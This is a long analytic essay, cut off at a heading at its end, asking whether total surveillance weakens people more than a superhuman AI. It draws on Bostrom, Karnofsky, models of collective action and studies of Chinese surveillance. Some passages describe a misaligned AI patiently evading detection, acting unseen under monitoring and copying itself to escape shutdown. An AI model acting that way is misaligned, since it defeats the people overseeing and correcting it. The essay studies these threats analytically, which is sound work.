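# Whether pervasive surveillance constrains people more than superhuman AI

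## The proposal for total surveillance and the claim that it weakens people more than AI

Pervasive surveillance is monitoring that covers nearly everything people say and do, in public and in private, with computers analyzing the results in real time. Most writing about it concerns privacy, crime and political freedom. A smaller literature treats it as a possible defense against technologies that could let a handful of people wreck a civilization. The central text in that literature is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Writers on AI risk have since proposed monitoring to catch anyone who builds or uses advanced AI recklessly.

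One objection to these proposals, largely separate from the value of privacy itself, is that pervasive surveillance reduces people's capacity to act against AI more than it reduces AI's capacity to act against people. This report calls it the asymmetry claim. Some AI systems may turn out to be misaligned, which means that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. If such a system became powerful enough, people might have to band together to stop it, and they would usually need to talk without it listening. Total monitoring would prevent that, but it might constrain the AI much less. Surveillance meant to protect people would then give the AI an advantage over them.

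### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than good policy.

His main illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. But suppose one could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not keep that secret for long, because other physicists would discover it too, and governments could not confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. In any large population,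 a few people would want to use such a bomb out of hatred, for extortion or from curiosity. Acting independently, they could destroy hundreds of cities.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and he gives it three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And human motives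 vary so widely that some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would help destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which capabilities of this kind are extremely unlikely to emerge even if governance stays as weak as it is now. Nielsen treats the two as ends of a continuum and suspects that many disagreements about existential risk come from where people stand on it. If the friendly hypothesis is true, most of the case for watching everyone disappears.

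Bostrom argues for surveillance in a vulnerable world by ruling out the alternatives. Censoring a dangerous idea only delays the danger, since somebody else will have the same idea. Controlling materials works when they are scarce, but not when they are as common as glass and batteries. Changing what people want would help only a little. He estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from black balls by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a given black ball would need one willing person or many thousands to bring disaster. If we spread our credence evenly over the orders of magnitude, halving the residual moves it down the scale by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order, which is 10 percent of a three-order scale and 5 percent of a six-order scale.

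That leaves the police, whom surveillance can help in two ways: it can reveal an act (detection), or it can make people hold back because they expect to be seen (deterrence). Deterrence requires less monitoring, because people may hold back even when nobody is looking. But it doesn't stop people who don't care about getting caught, and with weapons of this sort, a few such people are enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's proposal therefore depends on early detection. He calls the necessary capacity "preventive policing", meaning that the state sees someone preparing a forbidden act and intervenes before it takes place.

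Total surveillance would help most against black balls that make destruction easy for individuals. Where the danger comes from governments with strong incentives to strike first, a government's ability to watch its own citizens does not solve the problem, and Bostrom finds it equally plausible that better domestic control would make such conflicts worse. For those cases he calls for global governance. In a note, he places a race to build machine superintelligence among the cases that depend on the incentives of powerful actors, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. His paper therefore supports watching everybody to stop homemade bombs much more directly than to stop dangerous AI. Its support for the latter would grow if a few people could ever build dangerous AI with ordinary equipment.

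### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes what intensive preventive policing might look like and calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after the prison that Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard could see any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name Bostrom made deliberately Orwellian to remind readers of the full range of ways the system could be used. The tag has cameras and microphones that point in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. Software identifies what the wearer is doing in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

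When the software flags something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that runs around the clock. There a "freedom officer" watches on several screens and listens through headphones. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view over an audio link, or can send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone. Wearers who carry on after repeated warnings may face arrest. People may remove the tag only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which in the vignette include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

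As safeguards, software blurs intimate body parts and can hold back faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers. In a note, Bostrom adds a variant in which the system sends an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. He also mentions a partial version that would cover only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" and might replace locking them up.

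The paper's best-known figure is a hypothetical price of around $140 per person per year. Bostrom reckons that if the cost of the system fell to that level, monitoring the whole world's population would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. He offers $140 as an example of a price that cheaper cameras, storage and computing might make possible, and doesn't claim that anyone could run the system for that today. At that price, he expects the system to save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

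He is more guarded about whether total surveillance would work. That depends on how long an attacker needs, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from innocent behavior. If a man stacks glass and batteries in his kitchen, his preparations are fairly easy to see and recognize. It is much less clear how visible or recognizable a misaligned AI's preparations would be.

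Encryption and anonymity tools make the digital world harder to watch than the physical one, but Bostrom replies that good enough surveillance of physical space would also reveal what people do online. The authorities would not need to crack any ciphers, since they could see everything users type and everything on their screens. This is probably right about human plotters, who can be fitted with a tag and who work at a keyboard. An AI system has no body to tag, and the Panopticon would not record what it does on a server that no human is looking at. The Panopticon would still catch a good deal of what passes between an AI and the people it deals with, but nearly all of the watching falls on humans because they were the threat Bostrom had in mind.

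### What Bostrom does and does not endorse

After Bostrom presented these ideas in a TED talk in April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell published *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* (2019). The headline presents him as an advocate, but he says in the report that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He says his point is that a general capacity to survive a black ball would require extremely effective preventive policing, backed by mass surveillance, and ways to resolve the worst global coordination problems. He also grants that the downsides are huge.

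In the paper, Bostrom calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he declines to say whether they do. Among the costs he lists is that better tools of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. Followers of a dominant ideology could impose it on every part of life, and people who believe that everything they say is on the record might become cautious and bland. He also worries that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad one might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way.

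These drawbacks are hard to avoid because a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning, which is too little time to build a Panopticon. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly idle until someone turns it on, which he acknowledges would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He hopes it could be designed to run only with the consent of several independent parties. He also suggests that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. He leaves it to others to explore how likely such safeguards are to work in practice.

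In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he was more specific about what AI adds to surveillance. He pointed out that governments have long been able to collect people's calls and messages but could do little with them because people had to review them. AI can analyze everyone's political opinions at once. Combined with face recognition and payment records, this would give a regime a good idea of what each citizen does, whom they know and what they intend, and might make the regime "immune to overthrow". He also counted a global surveillance dystopia that could never be overthrown as a possible existential catastrophe, if it were bad enough.

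### From dangerous people to dangerous AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the idea of monitoring to AI. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) describes a dilemma in which a careful developer may cause a disaster itself if it moves too fast, but lets careless developers get ahead if it moves too slowly. He divides companies and governments into cautious and incautious ones, and hopes the cautious ones together will always have enough power to contain the rest.

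Karnofsky calls the first global monitoring. It begins with tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous. Leading companies promise not to build or deploy systems that fail, newer companies feel pressure to follow, and in time governments write similar rules into regulations and treaties. To enforce them, Karnofsky imagines governments watching for AI projects that use huge amounts of computing power and have volunteered nothing about their safety practices, much as the United States already watches other countries, without their permission, for signs of nuclear weapons work. If necessary, governments would stop these projects with sanctions, cyberattacks or even military force. He thinks reliable monitoring could greatly reduce the threat, and a partial version could buy time.

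His other proposal is defensive deployment. Once cautious developers have good reason to believe that an AI system is safe, they deploy it quickly and widely, so that defenses are in place before dangerous systems appear. Safe AI would find and patch security holes before a misaligned system could exploit them. Competition from equally capable systems would also make it harder for a misaligned system to make money or win allies. Safe AI could also do some of the monitoring. A few months earlier, Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) had described tools that companies and governments would use to look for dangerous actions "by misaligned AIs or by AI-assisted humans". He also considered AI systems that help a government or an international body detect violations of an agreement and enforce it, which he said raises many concerns of its own.

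*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises a blunter possibility. The first AI with general, human-like abilities, or the people in charge of it, might sabotage rival projects by breaking into their software, then keep up "elaborate monitoring" to prevent new ones. The essay warns that the attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war.

Nobody in these scenarios wears a tag, and Karnofsky's monitors look for large projects. Such projects are few and conspicuous, so the asymmetry claim is a weaker objection to his proposal than to the Panopticon. His proposal could become more like the Panopticon, however, if dangerous systems come to need less computing power. More people could then run one, and a government determined to stop them all would have to look into more homes.

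### The argument in steps

Three more terms are needed to state the argument exactly. Superhuman AI is an AI system that outperforms the best people at most intellectual work, including planning and deception. A takeover occurs when one AI system, or several acting together, gains control that people can no longer reverse. The operator of a surveillance system is whoever controls it and decides what to do with its findings. With these in hand, the argument goes:

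1. Stopping a takeover may require people to organize.
2. Organizing against a powerful opponent needs some privacy.
3. Pervasive surveillance removes that privacy.
4. A sufficiently capable AI can still act unnoticed under the same surveillance.
5. So people lose more than AI does, and relative power shifts toward AI.

The conclusion is about a ratio. Let *H* stand for people's capacity to act against AI and *A* for AI's capacity to act against people, with a subscript 0 for a world without pervasive surveillance and 1 for a world with it. The asymmetry claim is then

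*H*₁ / *H*₀ < *A*₁ / *A*₀.

Suppose surveillance cuts people's capacity to a tenth of what it was and AI's capacity to a half. Both are weaker, but people now have only a fifth of their former strength relative to the AI. It is therefore enough for Premise 4 that surveillance weakens the AI proportionally less than it weakens people, even if the AI is not invisible. For the same reason, the first four premises do not strictly entail the fifth. They make it plausible that people lose a lot and that AI keeps something, but one still has to compare the amounts.

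There is another gap, between premises 2 and 3. To organize against an AI, people need privacy from the AI, but the Panopticon takes away their privacy from its operator. They lose both if the AI can get at the operator's data, which is easy to imagine when an AI is what reads it. They also can't organize if the operator suppresses independent organizing for its own reasons, as despots do. But an operator that was on the people's side and kept its data to itself might leave them room to organize, or might do the organizing for them. Premise 3 therefore needs an assumption about who is in charge, which the argument as it stands doesn't include.

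Bostrom and Karnofsky want monitoring mainly to prevent a disaster from starting. The asymmetry claim is about what happens after one has started, when a dangerous AI is already at work and people are looking for a way to stop it. The argument's five steps establish a drawback of surveillance, but someone could accept them all and still favor surveillance if it made that situation rare enough.

No one seems to have made the whole argument, but parts of it appear in works written mostly for other purposes. Premise 1 resembles Karnofsky's hope that cautious companies and governments can together contain the others, although he has institutions in mind rather than a resistance movement. He also advises cautious actors to keep some information from the incautious, which is at least loosely related to premise 2. Premise 3 is close to what Bostrom says about despots and rebellion, and closer still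 to his remark about a regime that nobody can overthrow. The nearest match for premise 4 is Karnofsky's warning that if developers simply punish bad behavior whenever they see it, and trust a system once the bad behavior stops, they may in effect train it to "patiently evade detection" until misbehaving would succeed. The warning assumes that standard training methods produce dangerous aims in the first place, so it is a reason to take premise 4 seriously but doesn't prove it. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that universal surveillance presupposes a hegemon and so cannot work in a world without one, a passage that drew comment under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong.

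A note near the end of Bostrom's paper comes closest to combining the parts of the asymmetry claim. Rulers who might be willing to kill much of their own population have so far had reason to fear revolt and economic collapse. Bostrom imagines technology that loosens both restraints, with robots replacing workers and a highly centralized AI police force reliably suppressing any resistance. A human ruler still gives the police force its orders. The asymmetry claim only requires that the AI give the orders instead, but Bostrom does not make that change.

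## Why resistance depends on private coordination

The argument's first two premises are that stopping a takeover may require people to organize, and that organizing against a powerful opponent needs some privacy. Neither is mainly about AI. Social scientists have long asked why people who want the same change often fail to act on it, and a large part of their answer is that everybody is waiting for somebody else. This explanation supports the first premise fairly directly, but it supports the second for some kinds of resistance and counts against it for others.

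### Waiting for the others

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) studies choices, such as whether to join a riot, where how worthwhile it is to join depends on how many other people do. Numbers matter partly because each rioter is less likely to be arrested in a bigger riot. People also differ in how much safety they want. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must already have joined before that person will. Granovetter calls people with a threshold of 0 instigators, because they will act alone. Someone with a threshold of 80 percent joins only when most of the others have. The model also applies to many other choices, including whether to strike. Workers consider how many colleagues have committed themselves, and Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

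In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody joins the instigator and the riot ends. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

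Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by time *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and people stop joining once *F*(*r*) = *r*. According to *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), for all *N* members of a group to join, more than *L* of them must have a threshold of *L* people or fewer, for every number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1.

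Suppose people come to fear identification, and each now wants one more companion than before. The thresholds in the square now run from 1 to 100. The condition at *L* = 0 requires someone with a threshold of 0. There is no such person, so nobody starts, even though everybody is only slightly more cautious than in the crowd that rioted.

This example is weak evidence because adding one to every threshold removes all instigators by construction, so it would stop even a crowd that had fifty of them. Fear may not move real instigators. If the one instigator stays at 0 while the other 99 thresholds rise by one, only one person acts. But if the crowd starts with two instigators, with thresholds of 0, 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 98, and both stay at 0 while the others rise by one, all 100 people still join. The effect of a little extra fear therefore depends on details that nobody is likely to know,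 not even whoever runs the surveillance. Surveillance might also make some people angry enough to lower their thresholds.

Macy and Evtushenko raise a different doubt. In the original model, people never act unless their threshold is met, but real people sometimes act on impulse. When they add some randomness to each decision, instigators can emerge by chance in a group that had none. At the lower of their two main noise settings, about three people in the square with thresholds from 1 to 100 would act in the first round. Even that setting adds a fairly large amount of randomness, since someone with a threshold of 1 has a 45 percent chance of acting before anyone else has. Chance helps large groups most. In simulations with an average threshold of 25 percent, groups of 1,000 reached full participation within ten rounds, while the outcome in groups of ten stayed hard to predict.

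So fear alone probably would not keep a large population quiet forever. But an impulsive instigator only matters if other people see what he does, and preventive policing aims to reach him before he acts. Surveillance also undermines the anonymity that makes crowds feel safe. If cameras can identify each person in a crowd of 100,000 as reliably as in a crowd of ten, joining a larger crowd no longer hides anybody. The crowd's size then protects people only if the government is unable or unwilling to punish so many. For someone who was counting on anonymity, the threshold could rise by far more than one.

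### Hidden discontent

The people in the square can see who has joined, but not who would be willing to. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). Each person has a private preference, which is how he would vote in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which is what he lets others see. When the two differ, Kuran calls it preference falsification.

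In his model, a person deciding what to say in public considers both the reward or punishment for taking a side, including the company of others on that side, and the discomfort of pretending. The prospect of a better government doesn't influence the choice, because one person's public stand has almost no effect on who governs. Citizens who detest the regime will therefore keep supporting it in public while the opposition looks weak. Each will switch once he expects enough others to have switched, and those who detest the regime most will switch first.

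Everyone who pretends in this way misleads everyone else, including the government and the opposition. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, was still telling close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion, which began within weeks. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran says that such surprises would disappear if people's preferences were written on their foreheads.

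In Kuran's model, growing discontent leads to revolution only if people's expectations of one another change, or if the rewards and punishments do. Kuran thinks the French and Iranian revolutions owed much to governments that had relaxed their repression, which made open opposition less risky. Pervasive surveillance would make it riskier, and would also reach places that the Shah's police could not. In Kuran's account, an ordinary citizen knows his own private preference and perhaps those of his relatives and close friends. This tiny sample is his only reliable evidence of what people really want, and he loses it if people begin to pretend in private as well. A large majority could then want an AI system shut down while each of them thought that hardly anybody agreed.

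In Kuran's model, the government knows no better than anyone else how many people are ready to turn against it. An operator whose software listened to private conversations might know the rough number for a while, even though the people themselves did not. This advantage might fade as people learned to lie in private too, but that would make it even harder for them to find one another.

### Common knowledge

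Even when people find out that others agree with them, they may still not act. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) describes protest as a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part only if enough others do, rather than a free-rider problem, in which each person would rather stay home whatever the others do. To join, I need to know that you are willing. But you will come only if you think I am coming, so I also need to know that you know I am willing, and so on without end. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

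A fact can be known to everyone without being common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives for class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, everybody learns that everybody knows, though no one learns anything new about the instructor.

Chwe thinks governments understand this well. When Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise bread prices in Egypt in 1977, major riots broke out. Afterwards the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Any customer could notice that his own loaf had shrunk, but he couldn't tell how many others had noticed. Chwe gives the same explanation for why censors target mass meetings, flags and even graffiti. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance,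 and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) reports a similar pattern in China, where censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that might lead to collective action.

A dozen people in a room can have common knowledge of a plan that nobody outside has heard of. This answers an objection to the second premise. Chwe calls common knowledge "in some sense the opposite of a secret", so if people need it to act together, privacy might seem to hinder them more than it helps.

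Chwe shows how small groups do this with an example of four people, each of whom will act only if at least three of them do. If they stand in a square and each talks only to her two neighbors, each knows of three willing people, herself and both neighbors. But she hasn't heard from the person opposite, and if that person is unwilling, her neighbors will each know of only two willing people and stay home. She can't rule this out, so she stays home too, and so do the others. If instead three of them all talk to one another and the fourth talks to just one of them, each of the three knows that the other two have heard from each other, so all three act. Both arrangements have four lines of communication. Chwe uses this to explain why close friends, who tend to know each other's friends, can be better at acting together than a looser network in which news travels faster.

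He also applies the idea to Bentham's prison. In the original design, partitions between the cells kept the prisoners from seeing one another, and Bentham argued that people who had never seen each other could hardly plan to overpower the guards. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon has no partitions, so people could still meet and talk, but they would all know that everyone was being recorded, and this common knowledge would discourage resistance.

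In the example of the four people, the three have to talk to one another, but they do not have to do so in secret. An eavesdropper changes the result only if they fear what he will do with what he hears. Surveillance prevents this kind of coordination only if somebody is ready to punish people for it or to stop them.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

Suppose that somebody is. How large can a secret group become before it gives itself away? If each of *n* members independently exposes the group with probability *p*, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of exposure is

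1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Members | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 50 | 64% | 99.5% |

A group that wants at least an even chance of staying secret can have up to 34 members if each has a 2 percent risk of exposing it, but only six if each has a 10 percent risk. The risk also compounds over time. If each member's risk is 2 percent per month, a group of ten has about a 91 percent chance of being exposed within a year.

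Granovetter uses the same calculation for a different purpose. If 1 percent of a city's people are instigators, a random crowd of 100 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. If each of 100 conspirators has a 1 percent chance of giving the others away, the chance of exposure is also 63 percent. Adding people therefore helps an open movement, which needs only one person to start it, but makes a conspiracy more likely to include someone who exposes it.

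The formula's weak point is its assumption that members fail independently. If 50 members each have a 2 percent risk, the group's risk could be anywhere from 2 percent to 100 percent, depending on how much their failures overlap. It is 2 percent if all the members slip up on the same occasions, and 100 percent if no two ever do, because then exactly one member slips up on every occasion. Under pervasive surveillance the failures may well overlap, because one system watches everybody. It may miss all 50 members or quickly catch them all, depending on whether its software can recognize what the group is doing.

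The formula also gives every member the same *p*, whatever the group's size. In practice, a larger group has more to arrange and more people who need to talk, so each member's risk probably rises as the group grows. Uneven risks make exposure more likely than equal risks with the same average, since the careful members can't make up for a careless one. But people choose whom to trust and may leave out anyone they think is careless. The formula treats exposure as all or nothing, though an operator may learn one member's name without learning the plan.

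An AI system that plans alone has a risk of exposure of *p*, whatever that value may be for an AI. If several AI systems worked together, their risk would compound with each added member, as it does for people, except that identical copies might succeed or fail together.

### Finding allies, planning and acting

How much this matters depends on what people are trying to do. To resist as a group, they have to find allies, make a plan and, in most cases, eventually act where others can see them.

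Privacy matters most while people are looking for allies, because someone has to voice a dangerous opinion to a person whose views he doesn't yet know. In private, the worst that usually happens is that he confides in the wrong person. If every conversation is recorded, telling one person is as risky as saying it publicly, and he has to take that risk before anyone has joined him. Only people willing to act alone would ever have the conversation. People can still find allies whose views are already public, such as a legislator who has called for a ban, without confiding in anyone.

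A plan must be secret if the opponent could use a warning to defeat it. A union can announce a strike three weeks ahead and lose little, and the announcement may even get the union what it wants. But people who mean to switch off an AI that could copy itself elsewhere have to keep the plan from it, because even three minutes' warning could give it time to make the copy.

Open action, by contrast, has to be seen, and people have to know that everyone else sees it too. But a public event may still depend on keeping part of it private. An election's result is public, but individual votes are secret so that nobody can punish a voter for his choice. Kuran uses the secret ballot as his standard for what people really want. Bostrom's tags and sensors would cover most indoor spaces, including polling booths unless the designers made an exception.

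### The case for resisting openly

A good objection to all this is that most of the ways people could stop a dangerous AI involve no secrecy. A parliament could ban it, or a court could order its owner to switch it off. The people who maintain its data centers could go on strike, and crowds could demand that the government step in. The company that built it could shut it down.

Such actions work because they are public. A court order has no effect if nobody has heard of it, and a strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't notice it. A decision to shut down an AI that runs in many places has to reach everyone who runs it. Secrecy also keeps out the people a movement needs most. The crowd in the square grew because everybody saw the window break. Khomeini organized strikes and demonstrations largely to show how many Iranians opposed the Shah, which a secret meeting could not have done.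 If people are hiding what they want, somebody has to make it public before they can act on it.

It is also unclear whom people would be hiding from. Preference falsification, or hiding one's real views, depends on punishment, and in a country where it is legal to campaign against an AI, a campaigner may have nothing to fear. Surveillance could even help the campaigner, because a recording of an AI deceiving its users, played on the evening news, would give the public evidence and make the deception common knowledge. Much of the organizing has also been done already. The cautious governments and companies that Karnofsky relies on have offices, budgets and legal powers, and they don't need to recruit in secret.

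The second premise is false as a general claim, because people can organize against a powerful opponent without privacy if organizing is lawful and the opponent can't do much with advance notice. But a takeover in progress would tend to undermine both conditions. An AI that could influence the police or the courts might make opposition dangerous, and a more capable AI could do more with advance notice. The premise is most plausible for a period when open opposition has become dangerous or useless but secret opposition could still succeed. Whether there would be such a period with a superhuman AI is a separate question.

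Defenders of the premise can also argue that open action often grows out of earlier private contact. Workers usually talk among themselves before they vote to strike. Chwe mentions the study circles through which South Korean student activists mobilized demonstrations. He also mentions research on the civil rights volunteers who went to Mississippi in 1964, which found that people with close ties to other potential volunteers were more likely to take part. If surveillance broke up these early contacts, open action might never follow, even if it were still legal.

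This reply is often right, but it doesn't cover every case. According to Kuran, the crowds that brought down the Russian monarchy in February 1917 formed largely by coincidence. Rumors of a shortage had led people to queue for food in Petrograd. A large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, who were now on the streets. Hundreds of off-duty soldiers were outdoors looking for something to do, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. The Romanov dynasty fell within four days. Several factions were working against the Tsar, but no tight organization directed the uprising, and even committed revolutionaries had not expected it.

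Saxonberg (1999), in *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, finds that close-knit groups in Czechoslovakia could not have brought people out to demonstrate by having members monitor one another. The demonstrations took place after working hours, and people rarely marched from their workplaces as a group, so neither the organizers nor anybody else could check who had come or punish those who had stayed home.

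Personal ties can even hold people back. Granovetter and his collaborators simulated a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before he joins. When friends had more influence than strangers, the riot usually ended with one rioter instead of 100. Somebody who would have followed the crowd may hold back because his friends haven't joined.

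The reply also tends to confuse contact with secrecy. Study circles and friendships show that people often need to meet before they act, but not that they need to meet in private. Whether they need privacy depends on what the listener would do to them. Sometimes people don't need the earlier contact at all. The members of a sitting parliament, for example, already know how to reach one another and can vote on live television to shut down an AI system.

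## What surveillance has done to protest and opposition

According to premise 3, pervasive surveillance removes the privacy that people need to organize. Nobody can test this directly, because no government has watched nearly everything its people say and do. But many governments have watched some of it, and researchers have measured what happened to protest, trust and what people were willing to read. Their results mostly favor the premise. Yet several governments that watched their people closely still faced enormous protests, and East Germany's fell as a result.

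### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful measurement comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The four economists counted 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 in a database of events extracted from news reports. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. The economists also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between police or other public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one of these contracts, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

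When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Simply comparing prefectures that have more facial recognition with those that have less is therefore misleading. Those with more may have bought it because people there were already restless, which could make the technology look ineffective even if it worked.

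Weather offers a way around the problem. People are likelier to protest in some kinds of weather than in others, and the police have no say in the weather. The economists started with 18 weather variables, including thunder and visibility, and let an algorithm pick the combinations that best predicted unrest in a prefecture, taking into account whether unrest was breaking out elsewhere in China on the same day. They then asked whether weather that usually brings unrest brings less of it where the police already have more facial recognition. In simplified form, they estimated

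*U* = *b*₁*F* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃*FW* + controls,

where *U* is unrest, *F* is the facial recognition that public security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and *W* is how favorable the weather is to unrest. All three are in standard deviations from the average. The estimate of *b*₂ is 0.92 and that of *b*₃ is −0.23, so one standard deviation more of facial recognition reduces the effect of the weather by a quarter. For a combined measure of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the authors put the reduction at half, and their coefficients imply slightly more than 60 percent. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

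Controlling for a prefecture's economic output, population and government revenue hardly changes the estimated effect of facial recognition on unrest, so the result probably doesn't arise just because richer prefectures buy more of it. A well-run prefecture would presumably also have more AI in its public hospitals, schools and banks, but that AI had no significant effect on unrest. Past unrest and the career prospects of local leaders do not explain the result either.

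The estimate is imprecise, however, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so something else associated with them could explain part of the reduction. In average weather, an extra standard deviation of facial recognition is associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. The technology seems to have lowered some of the peaks in unrest without reducing it much on ordinary days. The paper does not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

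The study also doesn't show how the technology reduced unrest. The police may have identified people and tracked them afterward, or people may have stayed home because they expected to be identified. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Martin Beraja says the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest", which sounds like deterrence, but the data fit either explanation. Facial recognition also doesn't record what people tell each other. The study is therefore good evidence that surveillance makes it harder to join a crowd, but much weaker evidence that it keeps people from finding allies or making plans, which is what premise 3 is mostly about.

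Within two years of its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Many of these products were for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Government purchases of surveillance may therefore make it better and cheaper for governments that buy it later.

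### What Chinese censors removed

Chinese censors seem to try to stop crowds before they form. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) describe a system they built to download social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them. The system then checked each post repeatedly to see if it was still online. They collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics and analyzed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13 percent of all posts, most of them within a day.

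To find out what the censors were looking for, the researchers identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and the event behind each. Some events involved a crowd or a protest, a person known for organizing protests, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests before. During bursts about these events, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During bursts about ordinary news or a government policy, the share was slightly lower than usual.

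For a given topic, Chinese censors removed posts at similar rates whether the posts attacked or defended the government. They removed around 80 percent of posts about the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou, but about 10 percent of those about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. They deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's efforts to protect people whose homes it was demolishing, and left up one that called the city government of Yulin shameless and greedy.

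The censors targeted more than calls to gather. They removed posts about a false rumor that iodized salt protects people from radiation, which had sent shoppers in Zhejiang Province rushing to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Many people were suddenly doing the same thing without the government having told them to, although nobody had called for a protest or criticized anyone.

King and colleagues measure what officials feared, and officials may be wrong about what leads to protest. The researchers also could not see posts that people decided not to write, and they did not study arrests or threats, which may matter more than deletion. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts their explanation with the researcher Tai's 2014 claim that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations will often predict the same deletions, because a large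 protest also threatens legitimacy.

On either view, the censors did not need to silence everybody. Before people join a protest, they need to know that others are willing to act, and they learn this from news of a protest but not from a complaint about a mayor. An operator could therefore let people complain a good deal and still prevent them from organizing. It might even gain from this, since, as King and colleagues point out, a government that tolerates complaints learns what people think of it. Premise 3 requires more than such an operator needs, because the operator can leave most private talk alone if it reliably breaks the links between people who might act together.

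### Informers and trust

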